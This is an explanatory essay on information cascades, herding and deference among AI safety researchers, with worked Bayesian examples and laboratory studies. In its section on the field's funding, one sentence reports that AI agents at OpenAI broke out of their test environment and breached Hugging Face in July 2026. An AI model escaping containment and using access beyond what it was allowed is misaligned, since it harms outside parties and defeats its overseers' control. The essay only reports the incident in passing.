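# Information cascades and deference to leading voices in AI safety research

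## How agreement among researchers becomes evidence

AI safety research tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, including future systems far more capable than people. Most people who need a view on that danger, such as legislators, journalists and scientists in other fields, cannot check the technical work themselves, so they rely on specialists and give more weight to opinions that many specialists share. This makes sense if each specialist has looked at the evidence, but much less sense if most of them took the opinion from a few prominent colleagues. Economists model one way this can happen as an information cascade, in which it is rational for people to follow what others did regardless of their own evidence, so observers learn nothing new from their actions.

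Suppose fifty researchers all say that a certain training method will keep a powerful AI system under human control. They may each have assessed the method themselves, or one may have assessed it and the other forty-nine trusted that assessment. An outsider can't tell which from their statements alone.

### Five assessors

Suppose a method is equally likely to work or fail, and an assessor gets such questions right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. The assessor says it will work. There was a 0.7 chance of that answer if the method works and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't, so the odds are multiplied by 0.7/0.3. They are now 7 to 3 in favour, which is a probability of 70%.

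If five such assessors judge independently and all say yes, each answer multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, which brings them to (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. The outsider can then be 98.6% sure. But if the other four copied the first, they would have said yes whether or not the first was right, so the odds stay at 7 to 3. An outsider who mistakes copying for independent judgment will put the chance of error at 1.4% when it is 30%.

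Agreement can be strong evidence without being unanimous. If five independent assessors, each right 70% of the time, split four to one, the "no" cancels one "yes" and the odds in favor of "yes" are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1. A split among people who judged for themselves is therefore stronger evidence than unanimity among people who copied.

The copiers have acted reasonably, since each is still right 70% of the time, as often as they would have been alone. But the group gives up the extra accuracy of five independent assessors, whose majority vote would be right about 84% of the time. People who rely on the group's judgment are therefore misled more often, and the group's members may not notice.

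Full independence is an idealisation too. Fifty independent assessors of this quality, all agreeing, would push the odds to about 2.5 billion billion to 1, which is far more certainty than fifty moderately reliable people can justify. Researchers have read the same papers and used the same methods, so their judgments are correlated, and fifty of them provide only as much evidence as some smaller number of independent assessors.

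### Where a belief comes from

To tell the two kinds of agreement apart, we need terms for the sources of a belief. A *private signal* is evidence that one person has and others cannot see directly. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, recalls that during 2025 new AI models' behaviour made him nervous enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic, the AI company where he works on safety. Outsiders could not know about the memo until he mentioned it the following January. He also says that it "didn't age well", an example of how private evidence, like any other evidence, can mislead the person who has it.

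*Social information* is what a person learns from watching or hearing others. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who reads only that figure learns that a well-placed person is worried, but not what evidence worried him.

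*Deference* is holding a belief because someone else holds it, without assessing the reasons oneself. The standard example is AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level of capability. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected, without measuring it, that few of the people who quote a timeline have worked one out, and that the community's knowledge of timelines stems from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke proposed that people say whom they defer to. In one of the model answers, the speaker adopts the forecast of Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on the question, because she seemed to have thought about it most.

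An *independent impression* is what a person would believe from their own assessment, without counting other people's beliefs as evidence. The EA Forum's entry *Independent impression* traces the idea to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias by Rolf Nelson, who complained that it had no accepted term. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the present one. The word "independent" can mislead, because the term does not require anyone to think in isolation. A researcher who reads Cotra's report, tests the argument and finds it convincing has an independent impression that happens to match hers.

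In practice, a forecast can be partly independent and partly deferential. In another of Clarke's model answers, someone has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and got a median of 2030, but is not sure they accept the framework's assumptions. A commenter on the post argued that when an expert gives technical reasons for a forecast, listeners may believe they are weighing those reasons while really using them as an excuse to trust the expert. The commenter added that the reasons have usually been filtered a good deal before listeners hear them. If that is right, people will tend to underreport their own deference without realizing it.

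An *all-things-considered view* is what a person believes after taking others' opinions into account. For example, a researcher's own analysis might give today's safety methods a 60% chance of working on much more capable systems. She learns that colleagues she respects say 20%, and she settles on 35%. The 35% is the better number for choosing what to work on, but the 60% is better for telling a colleague something new, because the 35% already includes the colleagues' opinions.

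*EA Concepts* gives an example of the error that results when people report only beliefs they have already adjusted for other people's views. Aaron thinks the chance of rain is 60% and tells Max, who had thought 80%. Max averages the two and now believes 70%. Aaron then asks Max for his view, hears 70%, and averages it with his own 60% to get 65%. Had Max reported his original 80%, Aaron would also have reached 70%, so the error is five percentage points. Aaron's first guess gets three quarters of the weight in his final estimate because it already had half the weight in Max's 70%. In a community of hundreds, where opinions pass through many people, nobody can easily work out how many times they have heard the same one.

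### The field and its institutions

AI alignment is the technical problem at the centre of AI safety, a field that ranges from engineering standards to law. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, defines alignment as keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even under worst-case conditions. Others use the word differently. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes reliability at tasks, judiciousness in social matters and avoidance of an AI takeover. It cites work by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers focused on either of the last two tend to cite others who share their focus. So people who all say that "alignment" is going well may mean different things by it.

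AI safety research began mostly outside universities. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and his writings drew in many of today's prominent researchers, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2005 to 2024) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, helped establish the subject in universities. The field stayed tiny for a long time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, 600 of them technical, compared with a total of 400 in 2022. These are one person's estimates from team pages and LinkedIn, and one commenter thought they could be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Another, who was around in 2015, remembered at most thirty people doing research on existential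 risk from AI. Either way, most people now in the field arrived after its main ideas were in place.

Much of the technical work has moved into the companies that build the most capable models, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years. Leike discusses the plan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP. He later moved to Anthropic. Researchers often move between companies, nonprofits and government. Paul Christiano, for instance, worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, which the model-testing nonprofit METR grew out of. He later took a senior safety post at the US government's AI standards centre.

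Outside the companies, one funder dominates. It was Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it has funded AI safety since 2015. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gave the field $400 million in 2025, with $1 billion expected in 2026. The next largest donor in 2025, Longview Philanthropy, moved $60 million, and Longview itself had early support from Coefficient Giving. The same money pays for outside scrutiny. After AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and breached the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million Coefficient grant, as The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue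 agents runs on a $36m grant* describes. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, the outlet cited above for its article on the field's insularity.)

Ideas usually appear first on websites. LessWrong is a forum for people interested in careful reasoning, and many alignment researchers use it as their main meeting place. The Alignment Forum is its more selective offshoot, where authors need the trust of existing members to join. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supplied much of the field's money and staff. Discussion on these sites is quick and detailed, while journals are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. But few outsiders take part. The AI professor David Krueger once collected the reasons that safety researchers outside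 academia gave him for not publishing in mainstream venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

A recent case shows how hard it is to count independent opinions. Early in 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quoted three researchers, Leike, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who agreed that the hardest part of alignment still lay ahead. These may not be three separate assessments. Leike and Hubinger worked at the same company and studied the same models, and in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger thanked nineteen people for discussion and comments, including Leike and Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood. But Hubinger also explains his reasoning at length, so anyone can examine it without trusting him. He argues that people can find and fix a model's faults while they can still read and understand what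 it does, but lose that check once it is smarter than its overseers. It would therefore be wrong to count the three as independent voices, each right 70% of the time, which would move even odds to about 13 to 1, or as a single such voice, which would move them to 7 to 3.

### Claims that experiment cannot settle

In many sciences, it would matter little if researchers copied one another's mistakes, because the next experiment would expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, use this example in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* to explain why alignment is different. Nobody can let a possibly dangerous system do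 serious harm as a test. They point out that the field has to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. If that judgment is too optimistic, researchers may discover the mistake only after someone has deployed the system.

Researchers can test claims about today's models against evidence. Leike reports, for example, that automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, showed large improvements in Anthropic's models over six months of 2025. The claims that rest on judgment are about systems that do not exist yet, and these claims matter most for precaution.

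The field also makes little use of outside checks. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its central claim. The sample is tiny, one person did the coding, and a new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to run. Still, a reader who wants to know whether such a claim holds will often have little to go on except other researchers' opinions.

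Some researchers already think that most of the work is done. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research, and David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the risk of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, as Transformer reports. Leike and Hubinger disagree, so there is no consensus. A consensus could have direct consequences, because the more than 71,000 signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. The statement does not define how broad the consensus must be or require the scientists who form it to have examined the question themselves. In a US poll that the institute commissioned,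 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may get ahead of people. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that those limits could loosen as confidence in alignment techniques grows. Under such a rule, it matters a great deal whether many people became confident independently or a few did and the rest followed.

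## What an information cascade is

The earlier example assumed that four people copied. Two independent papers showed that careful people would often do so of their own accord. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) model people who choose one after another and can see what earlier people chose. Everyone in these models reasons correctly and cares only about being right, yet after a handful of choices, people stop using their own evidence.

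A person is in an information cascade when their best choice is the same whatever their private signal. So whether someone is in a cascade depends on what they would have done with different evidence, as well as on what they did. They need not be lazy, timid or keen to fit in.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch illustrate a cascade with the fate of their own paper. A referee can't judge a paper's quality perfectly, so news that another journal has rejected it is a reason to lean towards rejection, and news of two rejections is a stronger one. After enough rejections, even a referee who likes the paper should turn it down. That rejection will then count against the paper at the next journal, although it adds no new information about the paper.

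### Ann, Bob and Carol

The simplest version of the model has only two answers and two kinds of evidence. The safety method from before is equally likely to work or fail, and people decide in a fixed order whether to endorse or reject it. Each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and the signals' errors are independent. Each can see the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. The names come from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of work on these models.

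Ann goes first and has only her own signal, so she follows it. Everyone after her can therefore work out what it was.

Bob goes second. If his signal matches Ann's choice, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel and he is back at 50%, so he tosses a coin.

Suppose the method works. Ann endorses it with probability 0.7. If she does, Bob also endorses it if his signal is positive (0.7), or if his signal is negative and the coin flip lands on endorsing (0.15), for a total probability of 0.85. The chance that both endorse is therefore 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. By the same reasoning, the chance that both reject is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. So they agree 79% of the time.

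Suppose Carol sees two endorsements and has a negative signal. The probability of two endorsements is 0.595 if the method works and 0.195 if it fails, so the odds that it works are about 3 to 1. Her own signal multiplies those odds by 3/7, to about 1.3 to 1, or a 57% probability, so she should endorse. She would also endorse with a positive signal. She is therefore in a cascade, and others can't infer her signal from her endorsement.

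Dan, who comes fourth, sees three endorsements. But he knows that Carol would have endorsed the method in any case, so he has learned only what she learned from Ann and Bob, and he is in the same position as she was. Everyone after him is in that position too, even the thousandth person to endorse the method.

The other 21% of the time, Ann and Bob disagree. Carol can then infer that their signals cancelled out, so she relies on her own signal, as Ann did, and Dan is in Bob's position. Each new pair has a 79% chance of agreeing and starting a cascade. There is about a 96% chance that a cascade has started by the time the fifth person decides.

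### How often the crowd is right

The first pair to agree decides for everyone, so the cascade is correct with probability 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. For signals of accuracy p, the general formula is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

The formula comes from the same steps as the numbers. Both members of a pair choose correctly with probability p(p + 1)/2, and they make the same choice, right or wrong, with probability 1 − p + p².

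Anyone deciding alone would be right 70% of the time, so seeing everyone else's choices makes later people about five percentage points more accurate. If people could see each other's signals instead, each new signal would add information whether or not its owner acted on it, and by the law of large numbers people would almost surely end up with the right answer. It doesn't take many signals to get close to that. The table compares a late follower in a cascade with someone who sees 25 signals and goes with the majority.

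| Accuracy of one person's signal | Late follower in a cascade | Majority of 25 visible signals |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 69% |
| 60% | 63% | 85% |
| 70% | 75% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | over 99% |
| 90% | 94% | over 99% |

When signals are 70% accurate, a cascade gives the group about 18% of the improvement it could have had by pooling all its signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that this share is always below half and shrinks towards zero as signals get noisier, which is when people have the most to gain from pooling them.

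These figures depend on the coin toss. If Bob instead follows his own signal whenever he is torn, his choice always reveals it, and Carol falls into a cascade only when Ann's and Bob's signals match. The chance of a correct cascade is then p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or 84% in this case. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this rule in the revised version of their survey, which is why published figures for what looks like the same model can differ. Following his own signal leaves Bob's chance of being right at 50%, but it helps everyone who chooses after him. They would also benefit if Bob were slightly overconfident in his own signal.

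Banerjee calls this effect the "herd externality". People who ignore their own evidence do themselves no harm, but they withhold that evidence from everyone behind them. He points out that people might all agree, before they know their places in the queue, to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In this example, if the first 25 people chose without seeing each other's choices, everyone after them could follow the majority and be right 98% of the time. The drawback is that the early people would have only their own signals to rely on.

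### A herd need not be a cascade

"Herd" and "cascade" are easy to confuse because Banerjee used "herd behavior" for what is now usually called a cascade. In current usage, a herd is a run of people who all choose the same thing, while "cascade" refers to why a person chose it.

Herds and cascades can each occur without the other. Five assessors who examine a method separately and all endorse it are a herd, but none of them is in a cascade, because each would have rejected the method if the evidence had been against it. One person can also be in a cascade while the next is not, for instance because the next has much better evidence and acts on it.

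An observer can see a herd directly, but detecting a cascade requires knowing what each person would have done with the opposite signal. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, dealt with this by asking participants for their beliefs as well as their choices, but outside a laboratory people seldom say what would have changed their minds.

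### Luck at the start, and small shocks later

The direction of a cascade depends on the order in which people act. Four people might have two positive and two negative signals between them. If the two with positive signals act first, they endorse and so does everyone else. If the two with negative signals act first, everyone rejects, even though the group has the same evidence in both cases.

Banerjee gives a more extreme case, which he credits to an anonymous referee. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them then get private signals in favour of B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person's signal cancels the first's, so she relies on the initial 51% and goes to A too. She would also have gone there if her signal had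 favoured A, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. All hundred end up in A, even though their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

Cascades are also fragile. Suppose a thousand people have endorsed the safety method, following Ann and Bob, and someone then publishes a study against it. Studies like it are right about such questions only 60% of the time, so it is weaker evidence than any one person's private signal. The endorsements still amount to odds of only 3 to 1 in the method's favor. If the next person to decide has a negative signal, it lowers the odds to 1.3 to 1, and the study multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, leaving about 0.9 to 1. That person should reject the method, while someone with a positive signal should still endorse it. People are then acting on their own evidence again, so the cascade is over, although another may well form in the same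 direction.

The thousand followers made no difference to this calculation. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch contrast cascades with conformity that rests on punishing dissenters or on the benefits of doing what others do, which grows more robust as more people join. They suggest a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of the 84 growers who planted it went from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, and two years later it was back to 3%, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. (This could equally be a case of people trying something and not liking it.)

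Even a small, steady flow of public evidence makes cascades much more accurate. With signals that are 75% accurate, a cascade is right 81% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculate that this rises to 86% if about one further signal per thousand people becomes public, and to 98% with ten per thousand. But public evidence can reduce accuracy if it arrives too early. If a study that is only slightly better than a private signal comes out before anyone has decided, even Ann should follow it, and then the whole group relies on that one study. In the running example, everyone would be right a little over 70% of the time, compared with 75% without the study.

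People may also abandon a cascade because they suspect the right answer has changed. In one of the survey's examples, there is a 5% chance that the answer has changed, but the crowd's behaviour reverses more than 9% of the time. A judgement about a safety method could become outdated in this way whenever a new generation of models arrives.

The model assumes that followers know how little evidence the crowd has. If they mistake a thousand endorsements for a thousand independent judgments, a mediocre study won't change their minds, and the cascade is much harder to break than the model implies.

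### What the result depends on

The model makes strong assumptions, and some of them matter more than others.

One condition for a cascade is that people have only coarse choices. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol state probabilities instead of endorsing or rejecting. Ann has a positive signal and says 70%. Bob also has one and says 84%. Carol has a negative signal, which cancels one of the positive ones, so she says 70%. Everyone can infer her signal from the drop. Nobody is ever in a cascade, and the group gets steadily closer to the truth. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe this in terms of how *responsive* actions are. If a small change in belief always produces a small change in what people do, others can infer their evidence from their behaviour.

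But people usually round their probabilities, and rounding brings cascades back. If everyone rounds to the nearest 10%, the stated numbers still reveal each signal until positive signals lead by five, when the true figure is 98.6%. The next person will be at 99.4% or 96.7%, depending on their signal, and will say "100%" in both cases. From then on, nobody learns anything from what others say. This cascade is much less worrying than Carol's because it is wrong only 1.4% of the time. A cap on stated probabilities has a similar effect. If cautious people never go above 75% in public, whatever they privately believe, their statements stop carrying information once positive signals lead by three, when the true figure is about 93%. Having more options usually helps, but according to the survey, adding one can also make matters worse, for instance when people settle too early on an attractive middle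 option.

Another assumption is that nobody's private evidence is ever decisive. In the example, the best signal anyone can have is right 70% of the time. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied a much wider range of signals. They call private signals *bounded* if there is a limit to how sure a single signal can make someone, and *unbounded* if there is always some chance, however small, of a signal that brings someone arbitrarily close to certainty. If signals are unbounded, somebody in a mistaken herd will eventually get evidence strong enough to leave it, and others will notice and reconsider, so a herd can settle permanently on the wrong answer only if signals are bounded.

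With a continuous range of signals, there may be no cascade in the strict sense. In a 1996 draft of the same paper, Smith and Sørensen showed that herds must form even where cascades never do. With bounded signals, people can get closer and closer to ignoring their own evidence without ever fully ignoring it. Anyone could still go against the herd, but the chance shrinks so fast that from some point on nobody does. The survey calls this a "limit cascade", and it looks the same as an ordinary cascade to an outsider.

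Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe a rule of thumb they call the Two-Signal Principle. When private signals are bounded, the public record of people's choices provides no more evidence than about two of the strongest signals anyone could have. Once the record outweighs one such signal, the next person follows it whatever their own signal, so their choice adds no information. In the running example, a hundred endorsements and ten thousand endorsements both amount to less evidence than two positive signals.

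Whether evidence about AI alignment is bounded probably depends on whether it counts for or against a method. One reproducible demonstration that a method fails could be close to decisive, but no safe experiment can conclusively show in advance that a method works. So a mistaken consensus that a method works could be overturned by a single strong counterexample, provided that someone looks for one and finds it in time. A mistaken consensus that a method is hopeless might last longer.

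The basic model also assumes that everyone has the same aims. Smith and Sørensen (2000) relaxed this assumption and found that different types of people can form separate herds. They also found that learning can stall, with each type continuing to split between the two options forever and nobody learning anything clear from past choices. Something similar could happen when researchers give verdicts such as "safe enough to release". Someone who tolerates a 10% risk and someone who tolerates 0.1% can reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, and an observer who doesn't know their tolerances will struggle to infer what either of them knew.

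The remaining assumptions are that people act one at a time, and that they see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. A cascade can't form if everyone decides at the same moment. Several laboratory experiments vary how much people see of each other's evidence.

### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the classic test in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Students in groups of six guessed which of two urns an experimenter had picked at random. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held one light and two dark. Each student in turn drew a ball from the chosen urn, looked at it privately, and announced a guess, earning $2 if it was correct. A student's own draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. In the main version of the experiment, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one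 possible. Students therefore often guessed against their own draw because of what others had announced.

Participants in cascade experiments followed others less often than they should have. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and estimated from the data, for each situation, whether people did better by following their own signal or by contradicting it. Someone who only wants to be right should contradict their signal whenever it is more likely wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong passed about 2 to 1. In situations where following others was the better choice, participants mostly followed their own signal instead.

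Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, thought that this overstated the problem. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the draws that happened to occur, whereas the participants had been told the true accuracy. The two can differ a good deal in small samples. They redid the analysis with the true values, on a data set that overlapped with his by about 95% and contained 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. In the new analysis, participants switched when their own signal had a 61% chance of being wrong, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's. Participants made the better choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others, up from 44%, and 92% of the time when they should have followed themselves. They earned 87% of the possible money in the first kind of situation and 93% in the second, so most mistakes cost them little.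 The comment concludes that people are "moderately successful" at learning from others.

Both sides of this exchange agree that people in these simple games often follow others too little, although the word "herd" suggests they follow too much. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) found that participants who could see only their neighbours' guesses also copied better-informed neighbours less than they should have.

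This partly benefits the group as a whole. Somebody who sticks with their own signal when they ought to follow the crowd loses a little money but reveals a piece of evidence, as Bob did when he refused to toss the coin. Real herds should therefore contain somewhat more information than the ones in the model.

However, people sometimes follow the majority even when their own information is better. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) had seven participants, each with a signal that was right 67% of the time, guess publicly in turn. Eight others watched and then guessed in private. Some watchers had signals that were right only 57% of the time, and others had signals that were right 86% of the time. The public guesses never contained more than about two signals' worth of information, so watchers with an 86% signal should always have ignored them. But when the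 guesses against their signal outnumbered those supporting it by four or more, the average well-informed watcher followed the majority. These watchers did worse than if they had never seen the guesses. Watchers with the weakest signals made the opposite mistake and relied too much on their own signals.

This result matters more for research than the average does, because the people best placed to correct a mistaken herd are those with unusually good evidence of their own. In this experiment, a long run of contrary opinion was enough to make them disregard that evidence.

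It is unclear how much of this carries over to scientists. Participants guessed about urns or similar puzzles, knew exactly how good everyone's evidence was, and played for small sums of money. None of the earlier guessers was famous. A researcher weighing a colleague's view of an alignment method has to estimate how reliable that colleague is, and may overestimate or underestimate it.

### When people can see the evidence too

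The most serious objection to applying the theory to alignment research is that people in the field share much more information than Ann, Bob and Carol do. Alignment researchers write long posts explaining their reasoning, they attach probabilities to their conclusions, and critics reply in the comments. Under the model, this should prevent cascades, because readers can see the evidence itself and the stated probabilities convey much more than a yes or no.

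The usual reply is that reading takes time. Few people will read a long report on AI timelines and check its assumptions, and many more will learn its median date. Someone who has heard Hubinger's extinction figure, for instance, may never have read his reasons. Most of an argument's audience hears only a headline number, or just that a respected person is worried, which puts them in much the same position as Carol.

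The experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to both the objection and the reply. In it, 606 students, mostly in groups of eight, guessed whether an urn held six red balls and four green or the reverse. Each game had twenty rounds, and everyone got a fresh draw in each round. A single draw matched the urn's majority color 60% of the time. Unlike in the earlier experiments, participants guessed repeatedly and could change their minds. Some saw only their own draws, while others also saw the other participants' draws, past guesses, or both.

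Participants who saw only the others' guesses did better than those on their own, and were more accurate by round 13 than isolated participants were by round 20. Those who saw the others' draws learned faster still. When people could see both draws and guesses, groups of eight guessed correctly about 10% more often than groups of four. When they could see only their own draws and each other's guesses, the larger groups did no better. This supports the objection, since a field should gain from having more people if it shares its evidence, but may not if it shares only its conclusions.

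The students who could see every draw still copied each other, even though in principle the guesses gave them no new information. They relied heavily on the group's guesses when the red and green draws were nearly tied, and mostly ignored them when the tally was lopsided. So making the evidence public doesn't stop people from following one another, and they do it most when the evidence is hard to interpret, as it is for most disputed questions in alignment.

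In this case the copying helped. Participants who could see both draws and guesses were correct about 5% more often than those who saw only the draws, and agreed with each other about 10% more, probably because some people in each group counted carefully and the others could copy them. Copying helps in this way only while enough people are still counting.

Explanations can also increase deference. In an experiment by Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, participants followed a predecessor's advice more readily than they copied a predecessor's action, even though the two carried exactly the same information. If researchers behave the same way, a persuasive post may lead more people to defer to its author than a bare verdict would, including people who haven't checked the argument.

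Even a precise probability is hard to interpret if readers don't know what the speaker had already seen. When Carol said 70%, the others could work out her signal because they knew exactly what she had seen before she spoke. On a forum nobody knows that, so readers can't tell whether a bare 35% is an independent impression or an all-things-considered view. Bikhchandani and colleagues (2021) note that people in real networks often don't know whom an earlier person was able to observe.

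The reply is partly right. It shows that open discussion protects a field only to the extent that people use it, and that most of the audience for a technical argument gets a shortened version. It does not show that alignment researchers are in a cascade in the strict sense, where public discussion adds nothing. Some people do read the long reports and publish their disagreements, and because cascades are fragile, a few such readers can have a large effect.

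The strict model fits researchers' choices, such as whether to sign an open letter, take a job at a particular lab or fund a research programme, better than it fits their opinions. Banerjee's examples of herd behaviour include academics who pick a topic because it is currently "hot". If two hundred people work on one approach to alignment and five on another, a newcomer can infer something about which approach looked promising to the first few who chose, but perhaps very little about what the rest have found out since.

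## How a few leading voices come to decide for many

In the basic cascade model, Ann influences everyone after her only because she goes first. Her evidence is no better than theirs, and nobody has a bigger audience. In a real field, some people know more than others, or have a reputation for it, and some reach far more readers. Economists have modelled several ways such people can end up deciding for the rest. The models rest on different assumptions, and some fit AI safety research much better than others.

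### A first mover who knows slightly more

Suppose Ann's private signal is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and everyone knows this. Ann endorses a safety method and Bob has a negative signal. Her endorsement puts the odds at 71 to 29 in favour, and his signal multiplies them by 3/7, leaving about 1.05 to 1. If their signals were equally good, he would face a tie, but now he endorses. He would have done the same with a positive signal, so Carol learns nothing from his choice and follows Ann too. The whole group is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for late followers when everyone's signals are right 70% of the time. A slightly better study that comes out too early does the same damage.

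In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call someone a "fashion leader" if others think she has better evidence. The damage comes from her going first. The table shows how often late followers are right when the first two people differ slightly in accuracy and everyone else is right 70% of the time.

| Accuracy of the first person | Accuracy of the second person | Late followers are right |
|---|---|---|
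| 71% | 70% | 71% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% |
| 69% | 70% | 80% |
| 70% | 71% | 81% |

In the last two rows, the second person trusts their own signal over the first person's choice whenever the two conflict. Their choice therefore reveals their signal, and Carol can use it along with the first person's. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved more generally in 1992 that everyone from the third person on is better off if the first person is slightly worse informed than the rest, rather than slightly better informed.

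Some courts seem to have understood this long ago. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, and US Navy courts do something similar today. If the senior judge voted first, a junior judge with mild doubts would reason as Bob does, and the court would learn nothing new from the junior's vote. When the junior votes first, the court learns the junior's own view and still gets the senior's, because the senior judge is confident enough to vote on their own judgment.

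Having the least informed people go first does not fully prevent cascades. They still tend to form quickly unless each new person knows more than everyone before them combined, and Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in 2001 that this order is not always the best one. It is also unlikely to arise by itself, because people with the best evidence have the least to gain from waiting to see what others do and so tend to act early. In a 1997 model by Zhang, people know privately how good their own evidence is and can act whenever they like. Everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, and then the others follow at once. Something like this could happen when a new result appears and readers wait to see what a few well-known researchers make of it.

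The model works only if everyone agrees on who is better informed, and researchers seldom do. Someone who rates their own evidence as highly as Ann's will act on it, and others will learn from that. Bikhchandani and colleagues conceded that a wholly decisive first person is "often unrealistic", and that with richer kinds of evidence she would have disproportionate influence but would not decide the outcome alone.

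Her influence also depends on others' beliefs about her accuracy, which may be wrong. If everyone thinks Ann is right 71% of the time and the true figure is 60%, the whole group will be right 60% of the time. Such mistakes are especially likely when a reputation earned on one subject carries over to another. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of the basketball player LeBron James, whose choice of athletic shoes is an expert endorsement but whose choice of an unrelated product may not be. A researcher with an excellent record in training language models may likewise have no special insight into how governments will use them.

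But sometimes the leader is much better informed. If Ann is right 90% of the time, the group that follows her is too, which beats the 75% of an ordinary cascade. A majority vote would need nine independent assessors, each right 70% of the time, to do as well. So a field with one outstanding expert should not ignore her, but it can do better than simply follow her. If eight such assessors commit to a judgment before hearing from her or each other, and everyone then weighs all nine opinions by their reliability, the group will be right about 94% of the time.

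### When checking costs something

So far everyone has had a private signal and only had to decide whether to use it. Now suppose that getting the signal takes money or time. Ann goes first and decides it is worth getting, so she checks the method and is right 70% of the time. If Bob copies her, he is also right 70% of the time.

If Bob checks as well, his result will match Ann's 58% of the time, and he will then be 84% sure. The other 42% of the time, the results will conflict and he will be 50% sure. Overall, he will be right 70% of the time, the same as if he hadn't checked, so he won't check if it takes any money or effort. Carol knows this and treats Bob's choice as a copy of Ann's. That puts her in the same position as Bob, so she doesn't check either, and neither does anyone after her.

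This holds only if Bob can run just one check and it is no more accurate than Ann's. If he could run two independent checks, he could take the majority of the three results and be right 78% of the time. A single modest replication is therefore worth nothing to him, but a thorough one might be worth the effort. A check more accurate than Ann's is also worth something, because he could rely on it when the two conflict.

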